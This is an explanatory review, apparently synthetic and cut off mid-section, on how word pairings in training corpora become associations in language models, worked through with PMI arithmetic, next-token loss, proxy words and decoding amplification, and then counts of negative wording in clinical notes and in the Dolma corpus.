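# Word associations in language models and unequal outcomes between groups

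## What word associations are and how they could lead to unequal outcomes

In research on language models, an association is a model's tendency to link one group of people with a trait, role or judgement more strongly than another group. A model might link nursing with women more readily than with men, or violence with one religion more readily than with another. Models learn these associations from human-written text in which certain words often appear together. Employers, hospitals and lenders can use these models to read applications and notes about people, so researchers have asked whether word pairings in text lead to unequal treatment, and what developers could do about it without removing the words themselves.

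### Models, tokens and training

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates what is likely to come next. It works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. Zhong, in *Pretraining Large Language Models*, calls this a probability distribution over next tokens. To write a sentence, the program selects a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. After the words "The nurse said that", a model might give "she" a probability of 0.6 and "he" 0.1 (invented figures).

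The numbers come from a training corpus, the text on which developers train the model. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, counts a model as large when its corpus has hundreds of millions to trillions of tokens. One such corpus, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), holds 156 billion tokens of English from web pages, according to *Large Language Models* (Wollowski, 2025).

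Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction* starts its explanation of how chatbots work with this stage. The model receives a passage and predicts the next token, and a training procedure then adjusts the model's internal settings to make the correct token slightly more probable next time. This process doesn't require anyone to label the passages as true, fair or out of date.

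After pretraining, developers train the model further on instructions, people's preferences between answers, or tasks with checkable results. This post-training shapes how the model answers. Developers increasingly look to this stage for improvements, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's account of an international scientific assessment. Post-training can weaken an association from pretraining, hide it, or leave it unchanged.

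### The company words keep

Two words co-occur when they appear in the same sentence, document or window of a few words. They collocate when they often appear close together. Hauser and Schwarz (2023) give the examples of "crystal" and "clear", and "peanut butter" and "jelly". Very common words co-occur with nearly every other word, so researchers often use pointwise mutual information (PMI), a score that compares how often two words appear together with how often they would if they were independent.

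A neutral word can take on a pleasant or unpleasant connotation from the words that often appear near it, which linguists call semantic prosody. The standard example is "cause". People rated the word 5.13 on a scale from 1 (very unpleasant) to 9 (very pleasant), which is almost neutral, but the words that most often follow it in a large web corpus include "problems", "death", "damage", "harm" and "cancer". These associations affect how readers interpret unfamiliar words. When Hauser and Schwarz told people about "endocrination", an invented medical outcome, 72.9% thought it was bad if a substance "causes" it, compared with 48.5% if the substance "produces" it. A rough search of 13,772 words found 307 that usually appear with words noticeably more pleasant or unpleasant than they are. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applies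 the same idea to language models.

Labels for people also tend to appear near particular words. Hauser and Schwarz cite work that found "Black" often co-occurs with discrimination and "African American" with equality, although writers may use the two labels for the same people.

Other words change meaning depending on what or whom they describe. The National Cancer Institute's *aggressive* entry applies the word to a tumour that forms, grows or spreads quickly. In Merriam-Webster's *Aggressive* entry, an aggressive salesman is an enterprising one, which is close to praise. Said of a woman at work, the word is often a complaint. In *The abrasiveness trap*, Snyder (2014) collected 248 performance reviews from 180 people in technology companies. "Aggressive" was one of several words used to describe women's conduct when they led. It appeared three times in the men's reviews, twice in advice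 to be more aggressive. Because volunteers supplied the reviews, they illustrate the usage but cannot establish how common it is.

Better evidence on performance reviews is mixed. A study of one large technology company, summarised in Nittle's *The Language of Gender Bias in Performance Reviews* (2021), found that managers often judged the same behaviour differently in men and women. However, *Gender stereotypes, language and performance* found that "agentive" wording (roughly, the language of drive and initiative) benefited women more than men. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), quoted in Sanford Heisler's *Gender Bias in Performance Reviews* (2017), US Supreme Court justices reasoned that an employer who acts on the belief that a woman must not be aggressive has acted on the basis of gender.

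A phrasing convention is the usual way of wording something in a community or type of document. Doctors write that a patient "denies chest pain" when the patient has simply answered no, but in a newspaper, someone who denies something is often under suspicion. Hauser and Schwarz suspect that many words have different connotations in professional and everyday language, since a scientist may write "cause" without implying anything bad. A corpus that mixes web pages with clinical notes contains both usages, and a model can only use the surrounding words to tell them apart.

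### Four links from text to outcome

The path from a word pairing to an unequal outcome has four links. Take a hypothetical engineering job:

1. Pairing in text: the corpus puts "engineer" near "he" more often than near "she".
2. Association in the model: after training, the model gives "he" a higher probability than "she" in sentences about engineers.
3. Use in a task: an employer has the model score résumés, and the association shifts the scores.
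4. Disparity between groups: equally qualified women get fewer interviews.

A disparity here means any measured difference between groups in decisions, scores, errors or quality of service. Disparities can appear even when résumés don't state anyone's sex, because a proxy, such as a first name or a dialect form, reveals group membership without naming the group.

Word pairings in training text don't always lead to unequal outcomes. A pairing may not produce a strong association, because other passages in the corpus counter it or because post-training weakens it. An association may also have little effect on a task. In a résumé, for example, degrees and past jobs can outweigh whatever the model associates with a name. Most earlier work, on models that developers adapted through further training, found that a model's associations predicted its later behaviour poorly. In *Bias after Prompting*,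 Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) found a close correlation when they adapted models with a written prompt alone, though they make no claim about cause.

Groups with the same average score can still be selected at different rates. Suppose two applicants from one group score 70 each, and two from another score 60 and 80. Both groups average 70, but an employer with one vacancy who takes the top scorer picks from the second group. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, found that the usual comparison of average scores did not track who got selected in simulated résumé screening. They measured selection in two ways. The demographic parity gap is the share of one group's candidates that the employer selects minus the other group's share. The equal opportunity gap is the same difference, calculated only for qualified candidates.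 A model could do well on one measure and badly on the other if the groups differ in how many qualified people apply.

Disparities between groups can also have causes other than word associations. A model may process one dialect poorly because its training data contained little of it. Gallegos and colleagues also trace bias to the training procedure, unrepresentative tests, and companies that deploy a model in a setting its developers never intended.

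### Portrayal and allocation

Word associations can harm people in two ways. Representational harm comes from how a system portrays people. Gallegos and colleagues give the example of a system that replies "I'm sorry to hear that" to a user who has written "I'm an autistic dad". Harm by allocation is an unequal distribution of resources or opportunities such as jobs, care or money. Each can occur without the other, since the father loses no income from the reply and a rejected applicant may lose an interview without ever reading an insult.

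Researchers disagree about where the boundaries between types of harm lie. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats quality of service as a separate category, covering systems that work worse for some groups. Gallegos and colleagues class that problem under portrayal, giving the example of software that fails to recognise African American English as English. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) distinguish a system's behaviour from its effects on people, and define harm by the effects. On their account, a stereotype that a researcher elicits from a model in a laboratory is a possible source of harm, but it may not hurt anyone.

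How portrayal affects allocation matters more to whether word associations could lead to unequal outcomes than how the harms are classified. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* describes unequal allocation as a direct consequence of biased portrayal. Gallegos and colleagues write only that harms of portrayal can in turn perpetuate harms of allocation. The weaker claim is safer because a model that writes stereotyped stories might still score loan applications evenly, which can only be determined by testing the scoring.

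*Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate AI systems, counts 198 measures for harm by allocation and 104 for harm by portrayal. But a measure can capture less than its label suggests. Cyberey and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which thirty papers gave harm by allocation as their motive. Only four of those papers proposed a measure or a remedy, and all four studied how software classifies occupations, which is only indirectly related to hiring decisions.

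### True frequencies and exaggerated ones

Some associations match real frequencies. If nine in ten nurses in a country are women, a model that refers to nurses there as "she" nine times in ten matches the true proportion, but one that writes "she" ninety-nine times in a hundred exaggerates it. The exaggeration may come from training, which can amplify a pattern in the data. It may also already be in the training text, because people tend to write about what they find notable, and a model that reproduces that text accurately can still misdescribe people.

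What should a developer aim for? Gallegos and colleagues formalise two of the candidates. Under equal social group associations, a word $w$ that ought to be neutral must be equally likely whichever group the text mentions:

$$P(w \mid A_i) = P(w \mid A_j)$$

where $A_i$ and $A_j$ stand for the words that identify two groups. Under replicated distributions, the model's output $\hat{Y}$ must match some reference dataset $D$ for each group $G$:

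$$P_{\hat{Y}}(w \mid G) = P_D(w \mid G)$$

By the first standard, "nurse" should follow "the man worked as a" as often as it follows "the woman worked as a". By the second, the gap should match the one in the reference data. A model can satisfy both only if the groups are equal in those data. Somebody also has to decide which words should be neutral and which dataset to trust, and Gallegos and colleagues hold that no universal definition of fairness can settle these choices.

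A language model can often reasonably match real-world statistics when answering questions about groups. A student who asks what share of nurses are women should get the true figure. Problems arise when group statistics guide decisions about individuals. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a department that had required female employees to pay 14.84% more into its pension fund than comparable men, because women live longer on average. Nobody disputed the average, but the Court held that the surcharge was unlawful discrimination because many women do not live as long as the average man, and those women took home smaller pay with no compensating benefit in retirement. The Court reasoned that if a job requires height, an employer may not refuse a tall woman because women are on average too short.

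The department replied that without the surcharge, men as a class would subsidise women's pensions. The Court answered that lower-risk people always subsidise higher-risk people in group insurance, and that the statute protects individuals rather than classes. It added that men's heavier smoking might explain a significant part of the gap in lifespan. Separate tables for men and women make it easy to mistake that part for an innate difference. The Court still let employers consider the make-up of a workforce when estimating the cost of a whole plan.

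The ruling's reasoning applies fairly well to résumé screening, although the ruling interprets one American employment law and settles nothing about language models. The case against using the group average is, if anything, stronger for résumés, because a résumé contains direct evidence about the applicant, whereas a pension fund cannot know who will die early.

### Removal, reweighting, flagging and bans

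Suppose a corpus contains many performance reviews that criticise women as "aggressive". Removal would delete those reviews, or erase the association from the model after training. Reweighting would keep all the text but change how much some examples count in training, so reviews that praise women for the same conduct might count double. Flagging would leave the text in place and mark the phrase for a model or a person to take into account. For example, a manager might see a note that reviewers tend to use the word differently for men and women. Under all three, people can still write "aggressive", and a model can still use it to describe a tumour or a salesman.

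A blocklist is a list of words that cause a filter to drop a text or a system to refuse an output, regardless of how the words are used. Wollowski notes that the makers of C4 used one to filter out sentences with offensive words. That may be a reasonable tradeoff for slurs, but blocking "aggressive" would discard texts about aggressive cancers along with performance reviews, and reviewers could still use "abrasive".

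Word bans also miss words that seem harmless, such as "cause", which few people would ban because nearly everyone rates it neutral. Hauser and Schwarz make the same criticism of software that judges a text's tone from lists of rated words. Removing the names of groups has a similar problem. Gallegos and colleagues call a model fair "through unawareness" if its output stays the same when all explicit mentions of a social group are removed from the input, but a first name or dialect can still reveal the group.

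### Which studies bear on which link

Theory explains why a model would learn an association from words paired in text. Corpus counts measure the pairing, and association tests measure the resulting association in the model. To study how a model uses associations in a task, researchers run controlled experiments with pairs of texts that are identical except for one cue, such as a name, so that they can attribute any difference in output to that cue. Observing deployed systems comes closest to measuring the disparities people experience, but many possible causes are mixed together. To find out whether an earlier step causes a later one, researchers have to intervene by changing the data, the model or the marking of the text and measuring the effect.

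## Theory: how predicting the next word turns counts into associations

A language model predicts better as its probabilities get closer to how often each word follows a given passage in the training corpus. If the corpus pairs a group with an occupation, the model must pair them too to predict well. A small invented corpus makes the arithmetic simple enough to do by hand.

### PMI in a corpus of 1,000 sentences

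Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences, and each contains one occupation and one pronoun. Half the sentences have "she" and half have "he". "Nurse" appears in 200 of them, 180 times with "she" and 20 times with "he". The PMI of two words $x$ and $y$ is

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y) = \log_2 \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

where $P(x,y)$ is the share of sentences that contain both words, and $P(x)$ and $P(y)$ are the shares that contain each one. "Nurse" is in 0.2 of the sentences and "she" is in 0.5, so if the two words were independent, they would appear together in 0.10 of the sentences. They actually appear together in 0.18.

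$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{nurse},\text{she}) = \log_2 \frac{0.18}{0.10} \approx 0.85 \text{ bits}$$

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{nurse},\text{he}) = \log_2 \frac{0.02}{0.10} \approx -2.32 \text{ bits}$$

Each bit is a factor of two. "Nurse" appears with "she" 1.8 times as often as chance would predict, and with "he" 0.2 times as often. The two scores differ by 3.17 bits, or a factor of nine, which is the ratio of 180 to 20.

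If the corpus had no sentence with both "nurse" and "he", the formula would take the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. Researchers often avoid this problem by replacing every negative score with zero. *Why So Down?* (2019) notes that this works well in practice, although it isn't clear what information is lost. In the toy corpus, the replacement would discard the larger of the two departures from chance, which is the shortage of sentences pairing "nurse" with "he".

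### Word vectors compress a table of PMI scores

Before today's chatbots, language software often relied on word vectors, which represent each word as a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Words with similar uses tend to get similar lists. Word2vec, a popular program for producing these vectors, doesn't calculate PMI scores, but Levy and Goldberg showed in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* that one of its main training methods arrives at PMI indirectly.

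The method collects real pairs of nearby words from the corpus. For each real pair it also makes $k$ fake ones, by keeping the word and drawing a random neighbour, with common words drawn more often. It then adjusts the vectors to tell real pairs from fake ones. The vectors' dot product (multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results) determines the probability that a pair is real:

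$$P(\text{real}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\vec{w}\cdot\vec{c}}}$$

Take "nurse" and "she", with one fake pair for each real one. The toy corpus supplies 180 real pairs. "Nurse" also gets 200 random partners, and about 100 of them will be "she". The best estimate of the odds that a nurse–she pair is real is therefore 180 to 100, or 1.8. Under the formula above, the dot product is the logarithm of these odds, and the logarithm of 1.8 is the PMI. With $k$ fake pairs for each real one, the odds are $k$ times lower, so

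$$\vec{w}\cdot\vec{c} = \mathrm{PMI}(w,c) - \log k$$

The shift of $\log k$ is the same for every pair, so it does not affect comparisons between groups. With $k=5$, the scores for "nurse" drop to −1.47 bits with "she" and −4.64 bits with "he", but they are still 3.17 bits apart.

The shifted PMI scores can be arranged in a table with a row for every word and a column for every neighbour. Levy and Goldberg trained vectors on Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of 189,533 words, so their table would have about 36 billion cells. The word vectors and neighbour vectors form two much narrower tables that multiply together to give the big one, which mathematicians call factorising it.

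The result is exact only if the vectors are long enough to reproduce every cell. Shorter vectors approximate the cells, and training makes the errors smaller for frequent pairs than for rare ones. With $k=1$, the training objective was 31.4% away from its best possible value for vectors of 100 numbers and 7.4% away for vectors of 1,000. Short vectors are therefore more likely to preserve a stereotype that appears often in the text than one that appears rarely.

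Levy and Goldberg also found that a related method factorises a table of $\log P(w \mid c)$, the log probability of a word given its neighbour. A language model calculates something similar, but uses more than one neighbour. *A Simple Language Model based on PMI Matrix Approximations* (2017) brings the PMI result closer to language modelling by showing that it still holds when the "neighbour" is the entire preceding text.

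### Why next-token training copies frequencies

A language model in pretraining sees real text only. At each position it pays a penalty, called the loss, of $-\log_2 q$, where $q$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose every sentence about a nurse in the toy corpus begins "The nurse said that" and continues with the pronoun. If the model gives "she" a probability of $q$ and "he" the rest, its average loss at that point is

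$$L(q) = -0.9\log_2 q - 0.1\log_2(1-q)$$

The average loss is 1 bit at $q=0.5$, which favors neither gender, and falls to 0.47 bits at $q=0.9$. At $q=0.99$ it rises to 0.68 bits, because the loss is 6.6 bits whenever the nurse is male. The average loss is lowest at exactly $q=0.9$, the frequency in the text.

The same holds for any number of possible next words. The average loss splits into two parts:

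$$\text{loss} = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

Here $p$ stands for the frequencies in the text and $q$ for the model's probabilities. The entropy $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable the text is, and the model can't change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) use this in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* to show that only the true conditional frequencies minimize the cross-entropy.

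Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, gives the example "She is excellent at her role as a", which a corpus might continue with "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother", each with its own frequency. The loss is calculated the same way whether a frequency reflects grammar, the labour market or prejudice. It also depends on the weight given to each sentence, so a developer who counted the "he" sentences about nurses nine times would move the minimum to a probability of 0.5.

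Copying conditional frequencies isn't quite the same as copying PMI. The two are related by

$$P(\text{she} \mid \text{nurse}) = P(\text{she}) \times 2^{\mathrm{PMI}(\text{nurse},\,\text{she})}$$

which in the toy corpus is 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9. Now imagine a different corpus, with "she" in 200 sentences and "he" in 800, where "nurse" appears 50 times with each. The PMI of "nurse" and "she" is 1.32 bits, higher than before, yet a perfectly trained model would write "she" only half the time. A model's output depends on how common each pronoun is overall as well as on the association, so how well PMI predicts the bias of real models has to be measured.

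Real models only approximate the minimum. Saunshi and colleagues put this down to imperfect training, limited data and limits on what a model can represent. Thrampoulidis adds that the usual output formula never gives any word a probability of exactly zero, so a model can approach the lowest possible loss but never reach it. A larger gap in the argument is that most long passages appear only once in a corpus, or never, so the model has no meaningful frequencies to copy and has to generalise from similar passages.

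Even so, simple counts explain much of what trained models do. An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ tokens, and an n-gram rule predicts the next token by looking up what followed that sequence in the training data. A rule may also skip a word, and one that ignores "tired" will give "slept" less weight. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) found that such rules approximate a model's predictions well when those predictions vary little between training runs, such as in passages that are common in the training data. According to *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), which reviews this work, the best rule for each token matched the model's top prediction up to 68–79% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates how well the rules match the model, because the researcher chose a rule for each token separately. The 2025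 paper also describes five training runs of a small model whose predictions followed the frequencies of single words at first and those of longer sequences later.

### How the rest of the passage changes an association

Most current language models are transformers, a design that calculates each prediction from all the text so far and not just from one nearby word. The frequencies that matter are therefore those for the whole passage. Suppose the 200 sentences about nurses divide up as follows, with no sentence mentioning both the army and a night shift:

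| Other words in the sentence | With "she" | With "he" | Share with "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "army" | 4 | 12 | 25% |
| "night shift" | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| neither | 171 | 3 | 98% |
| all sentences | 180 | 20 | 90% |

A model that had learned these frequencies would link "nurse" with "she" in most sentences, with "he" in sentences about the army, and with neither pronoun in sentences about the night shift. An association can also appear in some contexts when the overall counts show none. If "teacher" appears 50 times with each pronoun, its PMI with both is zero. But "she" might appear in 40 of the 50 sentences about kindergarten teachers, and "he" in 40 of the 50 about physics teachers. A researcher who tested the model with a single sentence about teachers could find a strong association with either pronoun, or none.

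Experiments confirm that surrounding words affect a model's predictions, though often in ways that their meaning doesn't justify. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, asked five models to choose "he" or "she" in sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair". In four of the models, the choices correlated with people's ratings of how feminine each role is. They then added a sentence before it that referred to the customer as "her" or with a masculine pronoun, which gives no information about the mechanic. That correlation disappeared in nearly every case, and in most models the customer's pronoun became the best predictor of the mechanic's.

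Frequencies copied from the training text could explain part of this result. In ordinary text, a pronoun often refers to the same person as the pronoun before it, so a model that repeats the earlier pronoun will often be right. But Kumar and colleagues found that in 19–52% of sentence pairs, depending on the model, simple repetition could not explain the dependence on the customer's pronoun.

A word can also affect a prediction about someone it doesn't describe. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) compared the probabilities of "She" and "He" as the next word after sentences such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" and after sentences in which the person shopped there. In four models without post-training, walking past the store shifted the prediction towards the stereotyped pronoun 81% as much as shopping there did. We would expect this from a system that learns which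 words appear together, because "cosmetics" appears near "she" in many sentences that have nothing to do with shopping.

Context sometimes has too little effect. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which a sentence states a technician's pronoun and the model only has to reuse it. Adding one sentence about another person lowered accuracy by 34%, in a task where people make almost no mistakes. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) studied BERT in Dutch. In this older type of model, which fills in missing words, explicit cues to a person's gender often failed to override the association with their profession. According to the study, context can shift a prediction only if the model saw similar contexts often enough in training. In the toy corpus, the 16 army sentences might be too few for a model to learn the exception.

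### Why deleting a word leaves the association

If "she" and "he" carry the association, a developer might try deleting both. Suppose each sentence in the toy corpus also contains a first name. The name matches the person's gender in 95% of sentences, and this rate is the same for every occupation. After the deletion, no sentence contains a pronoun, but the names remain. Of the 180 sentences about female nurses, 171 have a female name. So does one of the 20 about male nurses. That makes 172 sentences, or 0.172 of the corpus. Female names appear in half of all sentences, so

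$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{nurse},\text{female name}) = \log_2 \frac{0.172}{0.2 \times 0.5} \approx 0.78 \text{ bits}$$

Deleting both pronouns from the corpus reduced the association from 0.85 bits to 0.78. A model trained on the remaining text would predict a female name for a nurse with 86% probability, compared with 90% for "she" before the deletion.

The name is a proxy for gender, and a less reliable proxy would preserve less of the association. If names matched gender in a fraction $a$ of sentences, the share of nurses with a female name would be $0.1 + 0.8a$. At $a = 0.75$, that share is 70% and the PMI is still 0.49 bits. The PMI reaches zero only at $a = 0.5$, when names are unrelated to gender. Weak proxies can also be more reliable together than alone. If both groups are the same size, two independent cues that are each right 80% of the time are right 94% of the time when they agree.

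Language models associate first names with gender. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) tested 470 first names in four models. The probability that a model assigned to "female" for a name correlated strongly with the share of Americans with that name who are women. Mentioning an occupation also shifted this probability, most of all for names that men and women share. An occupation therefore suggests how to read an ambiguous name, just as a name suggests an occupation.

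Deleting names as well still leaves proxies for gender among the remaining words. *Bias in Bios* (2019) found such proxies after removing first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from online biographies and training software to predict each person's occupation. An and colleagues reproduce one of these biographies with the names and pronouns blanked out, and it still describes a dietitian's experience of pregnancy and "becoming a new mom". A developer could delete "pregnancy" and "mom" too, but a hobby or a college may also be a proxy.

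### Links through shared neighbours

Two words can become associated even if they never appear together. "Boat" and "ship" may rarely appear in the same sentence, but both appear near "harbour" and "sail". Linguists call this second-order co-occurrence, to distinguish it from first-order co-occurrence, where the words themselves appear together, as "boat" and "dock" do.

Suppose "midwife" never appears with a pronoun in the toy corpus but, like "nurse", appears with "ward", "patient" and "shift". The two words' rows in the PMI table will look alike except in the pronoun columns. If the vectors are too short to store every cell, the two words will tend to get similar vectors, and "midwife" then gets a high score with "she" even though the two never appear together in the corpus. Levy and Goldberg call it intuitive that words in similar contexts get similar vectors, but they know of no formal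 proof that their method guarantees it.

In *Decomposing Implicit Bias in Distributional Semantic Models*, Apsel and Jones studied how much each kind of link contributes to ten associations that earlier researchers had found in word vectors. Eight were about people, such as men's names with careers and women's names with family. They looked for each association in 67.2 million words of C4, counting two words as neighbours if they were within five words of each other. Nine of the ten associations were statistically significant in the direct counts, and five were significant in the indirect counts.

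The exception was an association of mental illness with temporary conditions and physical illness with permanent ones. In the direct counts, words for both kinds of illness appeared more often with words for permanence than with words for impermanence, and the two kinds did not differ significantly. The association appeared only through shared neighbours. This is one case with six or seven words in each list, so the evidence is only suggestive. But a developer who deleted every sentence in the corpus linking mental illness with impermanence could still miss most of what produces the association.

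### What the counts leave open

This arithmetic describes pretraining, and corpus frequencies don't determine how large an association will be after post-training. Chen and colleagues could compare "She" with "He" as the next word only in models without post-training, because instruction-tuned models gave both words almost no probability at that point. They also asked all nine models in the study, some of them instruction-tuned, for the person's gender outright. In the pooled answers, the rate of "female" rose from 14.2% to 34.8% when the person walked past something stereotypically feminine.

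The counts also don't show how much an association will affect a decision. An and colleagues had models predict people's occupations from biographies while changing only the first name. Llama, one of the models, correctly identified dietitians more often when they had feminine names and pastors more often when they had masculine ones. The researchers also measured how feminine each name was in the model's internal calculations. Across occupations, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the bias in Llama's predictions and 0.76 with the bias in those of another model, Mistral. It sometimes failed to detect a bias, including for nurses.

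### Picking the likelier word

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and a rule then uses them to select one. This rule can exaggerate an association that the model learned accurately. Suppose a translation system must choose a pronoun for a nurse whose sex the original text doesn't state, and the model gives "she" a probability of 60% and "he" 40%. If the system draws at random according to those probabilities, it will write "she" in about 60% of translations. If it always picks the more likely word, a method called greedy decoding, it will write "she" every time.

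Many systems fall between the two, using a setting called temperature. Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Gets Unmasked?* that at a temperature of $T$, the original odds between two words are raised to the power $1/T$. Odds of 60 to 40 are 1.5. At a temperature of 0.5 they become 1.5², or 2.25, and the share of "she" rises from 60% to 69%. As the temperature approaches zero, the share approaches 100%. This affects research as well as products. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) avoided greedy decoding because it would reduce a range of answers to one, and used a temperature of 0.7, which on its own would still turn 60/40 into about 64/36.

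Always picking the likelier option is more accurate than choosing at random. If 60% of the nurses are women, a system that always writes "she" is right 60% of the time, while one that randomly writes "she" 60% of the time and "he" otherwise is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). But when the system always writes "she", every error falls on men. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) measured this kind of amplification in software that labels photographs. Women were the cooks in about 66% of the cooking pictures used for training, but in 84% of the software's predictions. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) reused predictions from that work and changed only the cut-off for accepting a label, which reduced the overall measure of amplification from 0.040 to 0.001. Much of the exaggeration therefore came from the rule for choosing labels, not from what the software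 had learned.

The starting imbalance can be tiny. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) proved that even the best possible classifier may choose the same category nearly every time when the input does little to distinguish between two categories. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) found that amplification occurred mainly when a person's group was easier to recognise than the class the model was meant to predict. This may well be true of résumé screening, since it is easier to infer an applicant's group from a first name than to predict their performance at work.

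However, greedy decoding doesn't always change the overall gender balance much. When Che and colleagues had Qwen, an ordinary left-to-right model, write stories about people in 60 occupations, greedy decoding raised the average share of female characters only from 78.6% to 81.7%. Shifts can cancel out in an average, because occupations that lean towards men and those that lean towards women move in opposite directions. In longer texts, early word choices can also determine a character's gender before the first pronoun.

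The selection rule matters more in diffusion language models, which fill in blanks throughout a passage instead of writing from left to right. Some of them draw a word for every blank and keep only the words with the highest probability, so they keep a less probable pronoun less often, even after drawing it. In one such model, Che and colleagues estimate that this reduces the chance of a 40% option to 22%. Filling in the most certain blanks first also pushed stories towards men. Asked for a story about a manager, the model put 66% of its probability on a woman, but with its default settings it produced a woman in only 21% of stories.

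Amplified outputs can also end up in the next model's training data. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found that systems which reproduce their training frequencies, as random drawing does, are more likely to keep a bias stable over repeated rounds. If each round of training adds at most $\delta$ to the bias, and each round's new data contain $m$ examples from people and $k$ from the model, the total increase can't exceed

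$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

With four machine-labelled examples for every human one, the limit is five times the increase from a single round.

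## Corpus counts: what training text pairs together and whether models follow it

If language models reproduce the frequencies in their training text, researchers should be able to predict a model's associations by counting words in that text. The counts also show whether people write about groups differently. Hospital records are good evidence on this question because researchers can link a note's wording to the patient's recorded race, insurance and diagnoses.

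### Negative wording in clinical notes

In *Negative Patient Descriptors*, Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022) searched 40,113 notes about 18,459 patients at a Chicago medical centre for fifteen descriptors, including "aggressive", "agitated", "compliant" and "refuse". Simply counting these words would have been misleading, because "compliant" is praise for a patient who takes the medicine, "noncompliant" is a criticism, and a "non-compliant balloon" is a piece of equipment. The lead researcher therefore sorted 6,818 sentences by hand into negative, positive and irrelevant uses, and the team trained a classifier on those sentences to sort the rest.

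About 8% of patients had at least one negative descriptor in their notes. The odds of having one (the probability of having one divided by the probability of having none) were 2.54 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, after adjustment for age, sex, insurance, other illnesses and type of visit. The odds were 2.66 times as high for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, as for patients with private insurance.

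In *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025) searched 13 million notes from another American health system for wording that casts doubt on what patients say. A doctor may write that a patient "claims" or "insists" that something is true, or call the patient a "poor historian", meaning someone who gives an unreliable account of their own illness. Context mattered here too, because "insists" expresses doubt in "he insists he has stopped drinking" but not in "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist".

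Such wording appeared in 0.82% of notes. Before adjustment, its odds were 55% higher in notes about Black patients than in notes about White patients. Adjusting for demographics, diagnoses, department and the clinician's role reduced the gap to 29%. Compared with notes about White patients, the odds were 15% lower in notes about Asian patients and about the same in notes about Hispanic patients. Terms for drug seeking, however, were less likely to appear in notes about Black patients than in notes about everyone else.

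Phrases that doctors consider neutral can also appear more often in notes about some groups than others. For nearly 200 years, doctors have written that patients "deny" or "complain of" symptoms, and trainees learn the habit from their seniors. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* found language of doubt in most of 54,936 hospital admission notes, and it was more likely to appear in notes about Black patients than White patients. In maternity care, *A Natural Language Processing Approach to Identify Negative Patient Descriptors* found a similar racial gap in five types of note.

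These gaps don't establish that individual clinicians were prejudiced. A patient may skip doses because they cost too much, in which case "noncompliant" correctly records the missed doses but gives an unfair impression of why they were missed. Diagnoses also affect the wording. *Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease* (Wesevich, Vangelatos and colleagues, 2026) used the Chicago records again and found negative descriptors in 14% of notes about patients with opioid use disorder. Among patients without sickle cell disease, chronic pain or opioid use disorder, the figure was 7% for Black patients and 3% for non-Black patients. After adjustment, the effect of opioid use disorder was 1.4 times that of being Black. But when Sun and colleagues left out patients with delirium, substance use or psychiatric diagnoses, the odds ratio between Black and White patients was 2.88, slightly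 higher than with them included. Diagnoses therefore don't seem to explain the racial gap.

Hospitals rarely publish patients' notes, and Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) found in *How does my language model understand clinical text?* that jargon common in clinical notes is often rare in pretraining corpora. The wording of notes is therefore more likely to affect a model when a hospital trains the model further on its own records or gives it a note to read.

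In either case, copying could increase the effect. Sun and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had typed only 18% of the text in hospital progress notes, and most of the rest came from earlier documents. One doctor's remark can therefore appear in a dozen notes, and a program that counts word pairs would count each copy as a separate observation.

### Women and men at work in the Dolma corpus

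To test whether a model follows its training text, researchers need access to that text. Most companies keep their training data secret, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its OLMo models. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, studied an early OLMo model and its corpus, Dolma, which has about three trillion tokens. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted the masculine and feminine words in sentences that mentioned the occupation.

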